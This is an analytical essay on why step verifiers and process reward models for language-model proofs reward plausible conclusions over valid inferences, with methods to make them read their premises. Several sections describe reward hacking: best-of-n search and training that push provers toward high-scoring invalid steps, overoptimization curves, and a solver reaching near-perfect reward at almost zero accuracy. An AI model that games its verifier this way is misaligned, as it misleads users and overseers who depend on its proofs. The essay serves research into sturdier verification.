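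Multiplying step scores can also favour an unsupported leap over a careful argument. At w = 0.4, a valid step with a plausibility of 0.9 scores 0.94, so a careful argument with ten such steps gets about 0.54, which is less than a single unsupported leap that scores 0.57. Taking the minimum, as Yang and colleagues do, would give the careful argument 0.94. Tafjord and colleagues multiply scores in *Entailer*, but they limit the problem by letting a premise stand without proof if the model is already confident in it.

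### How much weight do models give to validity?

The data from Bertolazzi and colleagues allow a rough estimate of w for prompted models that judge syllogisms. Averaged over plausible and implausible conclusions, Qwen2.5-32B accepted valid arguments 63 points more often than invalid ones. Averaged over valid and invalid arguments, it accepted plausible conclusions 35 points more often than implausible ones. If w is validity's share of the combined effect, it is 63/(63 + 35), or about 0.64. The same calculation for four other models, all answering without written reasoning, gives:

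| Model | Invalid steps with plausible conclusions accepted | Valid steps with implausible conclusions rejected | Estimated w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19% | 71% | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32% | 39% | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32% | 28% | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-14B | 9% | 39% | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-32B | 14% | 10% | 0.93 |

The simple model can't be right about individual steps. All ten models in the study have w above 0.5, so the simple model predicts that no invalid step will ever outscore a valid one. If Qwen2.5-32B gave every step the same mixture with w = 0.64, every valid step would score at least 0.64 and every invalid one at most 0.36, and it would make no mistakes at a threshold of 0.5. It actually accepted 32% of the invalid steps with plausible conclusions and only 2% of those with implausible ones. Its reliance on plausibility must therefore vary from step to step, and must be stronger on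 some steps than the average shows.

Newer models that write out their reasoning usually do much better, but in the tests by Poddar and colleagues, Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking got 86% of items right when validity and believability agreed and 58% when they conflicted. Part of that gap may come from a general tendency to reject.

### Why searching for high scores finds the exceptions

Suppose 1% of the steps a prover writes are invalid but score higher than any of its valid ones. The verifier's ranking would look almost perfect in a test on ordinary output. But if the prover writes n candidates and submits the highest-scoring one, it submits an invalid step whenever the candidates include at least one of these. The probability is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 15% for 16 candidates, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300.

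Training on the score has a similar effect, even if the prover has no intention to deceive, because it makes high-scoring outputs more common. In an idealised version, each round of training multiplies the probability of every candidate by e raised to its score, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. With w = 0.2, the invalid step in the first table scores 0.76 and the valid one 0.60. If the invalid step starts at 1% of the prover's output and the valid one at 99%, the invalid step becomes the more common of the two after 29 rounds and makes up 97% of the output after 50.

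Researchers have measured this effect in reward models, including some that score individual steps. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller ones to predict its preferences. They then optimised answers against the smaller models, both by training and by picking the best of up to 60,000 candidates. The large model's score for the chosen answers rose at first, then fell. For picking the best candidate, their formula for the large model's score is d(α − βd), where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the original output and α and β are fitted constants. This score peaks at d = α/(2β).

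Purely random verifier errors wouldn't cause this fall in quality. Gao and colleagues show that if a score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, true quality keeps rising with the score, though more slowly than the score does. In the mixture model, quality can fall because the prover gives up valid steps for more plausible ones.

Choosing among a few proofs can still help. *Entailer* did slightly better on questions when it picked the best of six proofs for the final claim than when it took the first one.

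More training data for the verifier might not help much. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive a limit on how much true quality can improve, which grows with the square root of either the amount of optimisation or the logarithm of the number of labelled comparisons, whichever is smaller. This law closely fitted their experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons. Doubling the comparisons from 150,000 to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 3%. The theory assumes that the labels are correct apart from random noise. If the labels favour plausible conclusions, more of them would not remove the bias.

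### Three kinds of harm

A proof can have a true conclusion but a worthless argument. "Copper is a metal. Some metals are magnetic. So copper conducts electricity" ends with a fact that the premises don't support. Six annotators rated *Entailer*'s one-step proofs for 100 correct answers. The system had checked all of these proofs, but the annotators judged that the conclusion clearly followed in just over 70% of them. Bad arguments harm people who use them to learn why something is true or to decide whether the same reasoning would work elsewhere.

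*Entailer* generated a proof that cooking food requires building a fire, from the premises that cooking requires heating the food and that fire can be used to heat things. The premises are true and the conclusion sounds plausible, but it is false because people can also cook on an electric stove. Tafjord and colleagues examined 51 questions that the system got wrong when it chose the answer with the best proof, but that the same model got right when it judged the answers directly. They attributed 47% of these errors to bad reasoning. The errors show that a step scorer can accept poor inferences, but they aren't clear cases of judging by plausibility, since the model's direct judgement of the answers was right.

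**A verifier can reject a valid but surprising step.** Tafjord and colleagues' model was unsure whether a suit of armour conducts electricity, but it was confident that armour is made of metal and that metals conduct electricity. A proof is most useful when, as here, the premises are more certain than the conclusion. A verifier that relies on plausibility marks the step down because the conclusion is uncertain. With a plausibility of 0.3, a valid step falls below the threshold if w is less than about 0.29. A prover trained on these scores would learn to avoid surprising steps, even when they are right.

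The same fault can block proofs by contradiction. To show that whales aren't fish, someone could assume that they are, conclude that they would then have gills, and point out that whales don't have gills. The verifier has to accept "whales have gills" as a valid consequence of the assumption. Qwen2.5-7B rejected 71% of valid steps with false conclusions, so it would often block arguments like this. This result is weaker evidence about valid steps from true premises, because their conclusions are always true, even when they are surprising.

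The more common error depends on the verifier. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) found that people and most of the models tested were more prone to accept invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions than to reject valid ones with unbelievable conclusions. Qwen2.5-7B shows the opposite pattern. The paper found no significant effect of believability on accuracy in a simpler task, which asked whether "puddles are bigger than seas" implies that seas are smaller or bigger than puddles. That result is encouraging for verifiers that check small steps, but one of the two options always followed from the premise, so the task never tested whether a model would accept a plausible but unsupported conclusion.

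### What remains when something else checks the final claim

An answer key, an experiment or a person can sometimes check the final claim separately. This catches a false final claim even if its argument scored well. But it misses false intermediate conclusions that happen to lead to a true answer, and it doesn't show whether the argument supports the answer. *VeriGate* (2026) describes the trade-off in training. Rewards for correct final answers are hard to exploit when the check is reliable, but they give no direct information about individual steps. Learned step scorers do, but they are easier to exploit.

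Rewarding only the final answer could also encourage worthless arguments. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that models learn to guess an answer and then check it because this beats giving up, and because the reward is the same whether the model derived the answer or found it by searching. The paper doesn't claim to have shown that the reward causes this behaviour, and suggests a controlled training experiment to test whether it does.

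A worthless argument for a true claim does little damage to a user who needs only the answer, but it matters more to someone who wants to learn from the proof, audit it or build on it. A verifier that rejects surprising steps still harms all of these users, because the prover learns not to write arguments that contain them, and a separate check can't approve an argument that was never written. When nobody can check the final claim independently, the most serious risk is accepting a false one, and people need a step verifier most in these cases.

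### Why absurd claims are harder to pass

The final claim is the conclusion of the last step, so the verifier scores its plausibility too. Suppose the claim is "whales have gills" and its plausibility is 0.05. If the last step is invalid, it scores at most 0.05, so a verifier with a threshold of 0.5 rejects it for any w. Fluent earlier steps therefore aren't enough to get an argument for an absurd claim accepted.

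The prover might get around this by making the last step valid and putting the error earlier. A false conclusion can follow validly only if at least one premise is false, and that premise has to be either a given fact or the conclusion of an earlier step. Checkers can guard against false additions to the given facts. For example, *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) rejects steps that cite anything other than the original premises and conclusions it has already accepted. The false premise then has to come from an invalid step, but that premise can be much more plausible than the final claim.

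Suppose the false premise has a plausibility of 0.95 and the final claim 0.2. With w = 0.4, the invalid step that produces the premise scores 0.57 and the valid last step scores 0.52, so both pass. Both steps pass only for w between about 0.38 and 0.47. If w is lower, the final claim is too implausible for the last step to pass, and if it is higher, the verifier rejects the invalid step. With a threshold of 0.5, both steps can pass only if the two plausibilities add up to at least 1. A final claim with a plausibility of 0.05 would need a false premise with a plausibility of at least 0.95, and at exactly 0.95 only w of about 0.47 would work.

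Scoring by plausibility therefore protects against absurd claims, especially when w is low. It protects much less against false claims that most people would believe, which may be more dangerous because readers are less likely to question them. It also blocks true claims that sound absurd.

### What happened when solvers trained on step scores

The best evidence that training can exploit a step scorer comes from Tiwari and colleagues. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition for school students. The only reward was the score from a process reward model. They summarise the result as rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%. The two training runs differed somewhat:

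| Scorer used for training | Reward reached | Accuracy on the problems |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5B | Above 0.8 | Peaked at 3–4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B | 1.0 within 100 steps of training | Fell to 0% |

The scores had stopped tracking the quality of the solutions. The low accuracy is less surprising than it looks, because AIME problems are very hard for a model of this size, and it may have written few correct solutions for the training to reinforce. But the high rewards still show that the scorers failed, because a reliable scorer would have kept giving wrong solutions low scores.

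The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of ignoring the premises. Both scorers always had the question and the earlier steps, and training could have raised the rewards by exploiting any weakness in the scorers. For the Skywork run, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained model's solutions to other problems without changing the mathematics, and 43% of the gain in reward disappeared. The mixture model includes only validity and the plausibility of the conclusion, so it leaves out the effect of wording, which mattered here.

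The Qwen scorer also mostly kept its high scores when Tiwari and colleagues swapped the question, but that doesn't show that the same weakness caused the failure in training. To find out, researchers would have to train the same prover against two verifiers that differ only in how much they use the premises, and nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

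## Can a verifier be trained or prompted to read its premises?

Developers can change the steps a verifier trains on, its training objective, or its prompt. Several of these changes make models respond more to their premises. But researchers have mostly tested the repaired models on the kind of broken premise used in training, or on other datasets where a model can score well by guessing. Neither test shows that a model checks whether the premises support the conclusion.

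### Training on broken steps

Proof collections such as EntailmentBank contain only valid steps, so a developer has to make the invalid ones. Yang and colleagues did this automatically for NLProofS, their proof-writing system. They altered each valid step by either removing some of its premises or replacing one with another sentence from the problem's list of facts. They chose the replacement by keyword search, so it probably shared words with the step. In the copper step, "Metals conduct heat" might replace "Metals conduct electricity". They labelled the altered steps invalid, shuffled the order of the premises, and fine-tuned RoBERTa to tell valid steps from invalid ones.

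A valid step and its broken copy have the same conclusion. If every valid step has one such copy, the conclusion gives no information about the label, so all the information about the label has to come from the premises. A verifier can't reduce its training error on these steps by judging whether the conclusion is plausible.

A verifier trained on EntailmentBank steps with premises removed or replaced may still learn something other than entailment. Most EntailmentBank steps combine two facts, so the verifier could learn to reject any step with a single premise. Some labels may also be wrong, because the removed premise was redundant or its replacement also supported the conclusion. And since nearly all of EntailmentBank's conclusions are true, the training data contains almost no valid steps with false conclusions.

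Yang and colleagues added another kind of negative example for EntailmentBank, in which the conclusion copies one of the premises. Such a step is valid but useless in a proof, so the verifier learns to reject some valid steps.

They also tested NLProofS on RuleTaker, a set of logic problems whose sentences come from templates. Here they made extra negatives by negating the conclusion. The search normally averages the verifier's score for a step with the probability that the step-writing model, the prover, gave it. These are the results when they removed one of the two scores:

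| Scores used | EntailmentBank: proof matches the reference | RuleTaker: right answer | RuleTaker: right proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier and prover | 33.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| Prover only | 31.9% | 67.0% | 91.4% |
| Verifier only | 29.7% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| No search | 31.8% | 64.3% | 84.2% |

The verifier added 1.4 points on EntailmentBank, about as much as results varied between training runs. On RuleTaker, it raised answer accuracy by 32 points.

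Every claim in EntailmentBank has a proof, so the system only has to find it. In RuleTaker, some claims are false and others can't be settled, so NLProofS tries to prove both the claim and its negation, and a simple classifier picks the answer from the two proof scores. The prover is trained only on valid steps, which doesn't teach it to give bad proofs low scores. The verifier is trained on invalid steps as well.

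The EntailmentBank result also understates what a good verifier could contribute, because a verifier can't choose a good step that the prover never writes. When Yang and colleagues added the reference steps to the prover's suggestions, exact matches on the validation set rose by 29.2 points. Giving every reference step a verifier score of 1.0 added only 0.8 points by itself, but it added 8.9 points when the prover was also suggesting those steps.

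The RuleTaker result is better evidence that the verifier uses its premises. The dataset's template sentences leave little room for world knowledge, so a verifier would struggle to reach 99.3% by judging conclusions alone. The evidence from EntailmentBank is weaker because a verifier can more easily rely on whether a conclusion is plausible. Yang and colleagues labelled 100 steps from each system by hand and found 77% valid with the full system and 65% without the search. The margin of error is about as large as this 12-point difference, and the comparison doesn't separate the verifier's effect from that of the search.

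### Do random swaps teach logic?

*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* applies the same idea to entailment classifiers. For each training pair labelled entailment or contradiction, Elazar and colleagues added a copy with a random premise and labelled it neutral. This makes a balanced training set about two-thirds larger. They also tried adding swapped pairs to GPT-3's prompt. These are the results on MNLI:

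| Model | Accuracy | Attentiveness |
|---|---|---|
| T5-large, ordinary training | 89.3% | 71.5% |
| T5-large, with swapped pairs | 89.3% | 99.7% |
| GPT-3, three sets of examples | 77.4% | 66.2% |
| GPT-3, four sets, half of them neutral | 78.1% | 69.3% |
| GPT-3, three sets with swapped pairs | 66.4% | 76.7% |

GPT-3's attentiveness rose by 10.5 points, but its accuracy fell by 11. It may have answered "neutral" more often regardless of the premise, which would explain both changes. In the row with half-neutral examples, extra neutral labels alone raised attentiveness by about 3 points. The 10.5-point gain is also imprecise, because the paper elsewhere gives GPT-3's attentiveness with three sets of examples as 62.0%, at the same accuracy.

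T5-large's result looks much better, since it gained 28 points of attentiveness without losing accuracy, but a classifier could achieve this with a two-part shortcut. It labels a pair "neutral" if the premise and conclusion are about different subjects, and otherwise uses the cue in the conclusion, as before. The first part catches nearly every random swap but almost never applies to ordinary MNLI pairs, where the premise and conclusion are about the same subject, so accuracy doesn't change.

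The unchanged 89.3% is therefore consistent with both a classifier that has learned to check the premise and one that has learned to detect a change of subject. The attentiveness score can't distinguish between them either, because Elazar and colleagues used random swaps in both training and testing.

An entity-preserving swap, such as the one about George Bush and Texas, would distinguish a verifier that reads the premise from one that uses the shortcut. The new premise would still match the conclusion's subject, so a verifier using the shortcut would judge the conclusion alone and often accept the step. Training on random swaps does not discourage this.

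The NLProofS negatives are harder because at least one original premise usually remains, but a verifier could still learn to reject them by checking whether every content word of the conclusion appears in the premises. The table compares this rule with the rule that the subject must match. The conclusion is always "Copper conducts electricity", and the other premise is still "Copper is a metal" in every row but the first.

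| Altered premise | Correct verdict | Subject must match | Every word must appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both premises replaced with ones about whales | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Metals conduct heat. | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| Some metals conduct electricity. | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| No metal conducts electricity. | Reject | Accept | Accept |

A verifier could pass the first two rows by counting words, so training on steps like those wouldn't force it to learn anything more. The last two rows require it to distinguish "some", "no" and "all". Adding them to the training data would help, but the verifier may again learn only what distinguishes those particular edits. Testers should therefore keep at least one type of edit out of the training set and use it only for testing.

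### Training against the cue in the conclusion

Some researchers have changed the training objective and left the examples alone. An ordinary classifier learns to maximise log p(y | P, C), the log probability of the right label y given the premises P and the conclusion C. Belinkov and colleagues start from a different goal, which is to predict the premises from the label and the conclusion. A cue in the conclusion doesn't help with that. By Bayes' rule,

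log p(P | y, C) = log p(y | P, C) + log p(P | C) − log p(y | C)

If the premises P and conclusion C are assumed to be unrelated until the label y is specified, the middle term, log p(P | C), is a constant. Dropping it leaves log p(y | P, C) − log p(y | C), so the model gets credit only for raising the probability of the right label above what the conclusion alone gives. Raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.08 bits, while raising it from 0.40 to 0.95 earns 1.25 bits. With exact probabilities, the average credit over a dataset is H(Y|C) − H(Y|C,P), which measures how much information the premises add about the label.

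Nobody knows p(y | C) exactly, so Belinkov and colleagues estimate it in two ways. One method attaches a conclusion-only classifier to the part of the model that turns the conclusion into a vector. The classifier learns to predict the label from the vector, while the rest of the model learns to make this difficult:

main model: maximise log p(y | P, C) − α log p(y | C)

conclusion-only classifier: maximise β log p(y | C)

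The constant α sets the strength of the penalty, and β sets how strongly the classifier learns.

The other method gives a fraction α of the examples a random premise P′, keeps the old label, and trains the model not to predict it:

main model: maximise (1 − α) log p(y | P, C) − α log p(y | P′, C)

This training teaches the model only that the old label should be unlikely, whereas Elazar and colleagues used "neutral" as the correct label.

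The argument for this second objective contains an error. The intended penalty involves the log of an average over random premises, and the paper replaces it with an average of logs. It presents the replacement as a lower bound on the intended penalty, but by Jensen's inequality it is an upper bound. Suppose the old label has a probability of 0.5 with one random premise and 0.001 with another. The intended penalty, −ln 0.2505, is 1.4, while the replacement is 3.8. The model can therefore get a large reward by making the old label extremely unlikely for a few random premises, without lowering its probability much for the rest.

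On the toy dataset, where a classifier had learned to look for the letter "c", both methods reached 100% on the test set without that letter when the penalties were strong enough. The results on real data were weaker. Belinkov and colleagues trained on SNLI and tested on 12 other datasets. The method with the conclusion-only classifier beat ordinary training on 9 of them, mostly by less than 2 points. It scored about 1.1 points lower than ordinary training on SNLI itself and 1.75 points lower on SNLI's Hard part, where it should have helped most. Belinkov and colleagues suggest that the Hard part may still contain cues.

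The method with random premises improved only five results, but by as much as 31 points. Four of these datasets are also in the study by Poliak and colleagues, which gives the accuracy of always guessing the commonest label:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Trained with random premises | Always guessing the commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICK | 25.6% | 56.8% | 56.9% |
| SPR | 52.5% | 65.4% | 65.4% |
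| FN+ | 50.9% | 57.0% | 57.5% |
| ADD-1 | 66.2% | 83.5% | 85.3% |

All four results are within two points of what always guessing the most common label would get, so these models may have been giving nearly every example the same label. The model behind the ADD-1 result scored only about 34.6% on SNLI, where that strategy gets 34.3%, which supports this explanation. Belinkov and colleagues also chose the settings for each dataset using labelled examples from that dataset, which a developer may not have for a new kind of argument.

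Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, looked for the cues directly. They searched SNLI's conclusions for patterns of up to three words, with gaps allowed, that usually came with one label. For example, 95.9% of the conclusions matching "A … outdoors." were entailments. They then retrained three classifiers without the examples that contained strong patterns, or trained a classifier called InferSent against a conclusion-only classifier, as Belinkov and colleagues had done. In the later versions, the main classifier gave extra weight to examples without patterns, and the conclusion-only classifier gave extra weight to those with them. These are InferSent's results on SNLI:

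| Training | All test examples | Patterns point to the right label | Patterns point to the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5% | 97.2% | 58.9% |
| Examples with strong patterns removed | 82.9% | 90.4% | 60.0% |
| Against a conclusion-only classifier | 81.6% | 92.5% | 59.9% |
| Same, with extra weights | 82.2% | 86.9% | 63.3% |
| Same, adjusting the weights during training | 80.9% | 78.2% | 67.3% |

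The last version reduced the gap between the two groups from 38.3 points to 10.9. But 19.0 points of the reduction came from doing worse where the patterns were right, and only 8.4 from doing better where they were wrong. A model that read the premises properly would do well on both groups. The 78.2% suggests that the model had relied on patterns for many of its right answers and hadn't learned to get them from the premises.

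Removing examples also shrinks the training set, so Liu and colleagues compared each reduced set with a random sample of the same size. Removing the strong patterns left about two-thirds of SNLI. InferSent trained on that set scored 60.0% on examples where the patterns were wrong, compared with 56.6% when trained on the random sample. A much stricter filter left only 4% of the data, and overall accuracy fell to 66.9%, compared with 76.4% for a random sample.

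Product-of-experts training takes another approach. A conclusion-only model trains first. The developer then multiplies its probability for each label by the main model's, rescales the products to add up to one, and trains the main model on the result:

combined probability of y ∝ p_main(y | P, C) × p_cue(y | C)

If the conclusion-only model gives the right label a probability of 0.9, the normalized product is already 0.9 when the main model gives all three labels equal probability, so learning the cue would reduce the main model's loss only slightly. If the conclusion-only model gives the right label 0.1, the main model has to strongly favor that label for the product to be high. After training, the developer discards the conclusion-only model.

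Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, uses this name for a simpler method that gives each training example a weight:

weight = 1 / (c^λ + ε)

Here c is the conclusion-only model's highest probability for any label, λ is 1.5, and ε is a small constant. Each example's training loss is multiplied by the example's weight divided by the average weight. On SNLI, accuracy fell from 89.3% to 89.1%, while agreement with the conclusion-only model fell from 49.85% to 45.00%.

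A weakness of the formula is that c measures how confident the conclusion-only model is, not whether it is right. An example whose cue strongly suggests the wrong label therefore gets a low weight, although it is the best example for training a model not to rely on the cue. A true product of experts would give it a large loss.

The results are also hard to interpret. Mathew gives the conclusion-only model's accuracy as 57.7% in the text and 45.8% in a table. The 57.7% figure can't describe the same test as both the 89.1% accuracy and the 45.0% agreement reported for the main model, because models with accuracies of 89.1% and 57.7% must agree on at least 46.8% of examples. If 45.8% is correct, a perfect classifier would agree with the conclusion-only model 45.8% of the time, so the fall to 45.0% would be about the right size. The listed weights don't match the formula either. For c = 0.38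 and c = 0.91, the formula gives weights with a ratio of about 3.7, but the listed weights have a ratio of about 10. The graph comparing values of λ shows simulated results. The paper is therefore weak evidence that the method works.

All of these objectives depend on a conclusion-only model finding a cue in the training labels. They have nothing to remove if the verifier relies on facts remembered from pretraining and those facts don't predict the labels. In broken steps like those of NLProofS, the conclusions don't predict the labels, so a conclusion-only model would do no better than guessing, even if the verifier preferred familiar conclusions.

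The methods that train against a conclusion-only classifier also need a separate vector for the conclusion, which InferSent has. The NLProofS verifier processes the premises and the conclusion as one text, so a developer would have to adapt these methods to it. Weighting examples and multiplying probabilities don't need a separate vector.

### Giving the verifier only the premises it needs

A developer who can't retrain a prompted language model can still choose what it receives. In *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 write its solutions in a format called Natural Program. The model first lists and numbers the facts in the question, then labels each step with its own number and those of the facts and earlier steps it uses, such as "#7 (by #2, #5)". A second prompt contains only that step and the premises it cites, and asks whether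 the reasoning is correct. The system accepts a solution only if every step passes.

Ling and colleagues compared this with other ways of checking on six sets of problems, each with 50 valid solutions and 50 flawed ones:

| What GPT-3.5 received | Valid solutions accepted | Flawed solutions rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole solution at once | 97% | 7% | 52% |
| One step with all the available premises | 66% | 48% | 57% |
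| One step with only its cited premises | 85% | 54% | 69% |
| Same, without a worked example in the prompt | 75% | 31% | 53% |

Checking the whole solution at once was nearly useless because GPT-3.5 accepted almost everything. Cutting the premises down to the cited ones raised the average from 57% to 69%. The steps were written in the same format in both cases, so the checker's verdicts must have depended on the premises. The worked example mattered even more, because without it the average was 53%.

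However, the system rejected 15% of the valid solutions, compared with 3% when it checked whole solutions. It rejected only 6% of flawed solutions to a task that involves joining the last letters of several words. Ling and colleagues suggest that this is because each step in this task depends on all the earlier ones.

Incomplete citations also delete premises by accident. In one problem, it rained 0.81 inches in March and 0.35 inches less in April. GPT-3.5 correctly calculated 0.46 inches for April, but cited only the second fact. The check rejected the step, which is the right response for a step verifier because the cited premise doesn't contain the 0.81. However, Ling and colleagues report that many rejected solutions had correct answers, which slightly lowered the system's accuracy on final answers.

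That rejection doesn't show what the checker would do with a familiar conclusion. A model can't have memorized the rainfall in an invented March, but it may have memorized that copper conducts electricity. The format also lets the checker use common knowledge that isn't in the premises, such as the number of days in November, so it might accept the copper step without the premise "Metals conduct electricity". Ling and colleagues didn't sort their flawed solutions by how plausible the conclusions were.

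A developer could combine cited premises with written reasoning. Written reasoning greatly reduced the effect of plausibility on judgments of syllogisms in tests by Bertolazzi and colleagues, but the results for the two methods come from different models and tasks.

### Scoring truth separately from entailment

*Entailer*, the proof system by Tafjord and colleagues, scores truth and entailment separately, so its model can give the claim that whales have gills a low truth score without lowering the entailment score of a valid step that contains it.

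To teach a model to judge a step's validity separately from the truth of its conclusion, the training set has to include valid steps with false conclusions, such as the six-legged rabbit, and invalid steps with true conclusions. Without them, a model could give the same answer to both questions and never make a mistake in training. A developer could combine *Entailer*'s arguments for wrong answers, which supply some of the first kind, with NLProofS's broken steps, which supply many of the second.

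Asking two questions doesn't guarantee two independent judgements, and *Entailer* still accepted many proofs that annotators found unconvincing.

The truth score might also allow a correction. If a step score were exactly w × V + (1 − w) × p, with V for validity and p for the conclusion's plausibility, a developer who knew w and p could solve for V:

V = (step score − (1 − w) × p) / w

With w = 0.6 and p = 0.9, the correction changes a score of 0.96 to 1 and a score of 0.36 to 0. But reliance on plausibility varied from step to step in the syllogism results, so no single w would be right for all steps. Subtracting too much would penalise valid steps for having true conclusions. The truth score is therefore more useful for detecting reliance on plausibility than for correcting it.

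### Running the ablation on every step

A system could also run premise ablations while the verifier is in use. After the verifier accepts a step, the system deletes each premise in turn and scores the step again. If the score stays above the threshold without one of the premises, the system refuses the step or sends it to a person. Such a score shows that the verifier's approval didn't depend on the deleted premise, though the step may still be valid.

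A step with three premises needs four scores instead of one, or twelve if the system runs each test three times to average out random changes. The loss of valid steps is a bigger problem. The hypothetical verifier in the earlier worked example still accepted 60% of the valid steps after the tester deleted a necessary premise, so this rule would reject at least 60% of valid steps.

Suppose that verifier has accepted 720 valid steps and 80 invalid ones, and that it still accepts 90% of the invalid ones after a deletion. The check leaves 288 valid steps and 8 invalid ones. This lowers the share of invalid steps from 10% to 2.7%, but it also discards 432 valid steps. If steps pass independently, a valid ten-step argument would pass about once in 10,000 attempts. If the verifier kept its verdict after a deletion on only 5% of valid steps, the same argument would pass about 60% of the time. The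 check is therefore practical only for a verifier that already uses its premises most of the time.

Redundant premises add to the losses, because a perfect verifier would still accept a step without them. To avoid this error, the system can delete premises one at a time, restoring a premise only if the verifier rejects the step without it. It refuses the step only if no premise is left. Suppose the copper step had the extra premise "Copper is one of the best electrical conductors". With a verifier that used the premises, the system would drop that sentence but keep the other two, so the step would pass. With a verifier that judged only plausibility, it would drop everything. If "Copper is a metal" were the only premise left, a person could decide whether the missing rule was common knowledge. This procedure takes no more verifier scores than testing each deletion separately, although the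 order of the deletions can affect which premises remain.

A version that takes less compute replaces all the premises with an irrelevant sentence and scores the step once more. Redundant premises don't cause problems here, but well-known conclusions do, because the verifier may accept them without the premises. Kumar and colleagues measured acceptance rates for supported claims of 85% with the source and 57% without it. At least 42% of these claims therefore passed both times, and this rule would refuse all of them, since it refuses any step that passes both times.

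The check also misses errors that don't come from plausibility. A verifier that counts shared words might accept the invalid step "Copper is a metal. Some metals conduct electricity. So copper conducts electricity" and reject it when either premise is missing. Every deletion would lower the score, so the step would pass the check.

Training a prover on the size of the score drop would reward it for repeating surprising premises as conclusions. The drop would be largest when the verifier finds a conclusion implausible alone but accepts it with the premises, and repeating a surprising premise is the easiest way to write such a step. These steps are valid but prove nothing new. The copied-premise negatives that Yang and colleagues used would teach a verifier to reject them, but a separate rule against repetition would do the same without mislabelling a valid inference.
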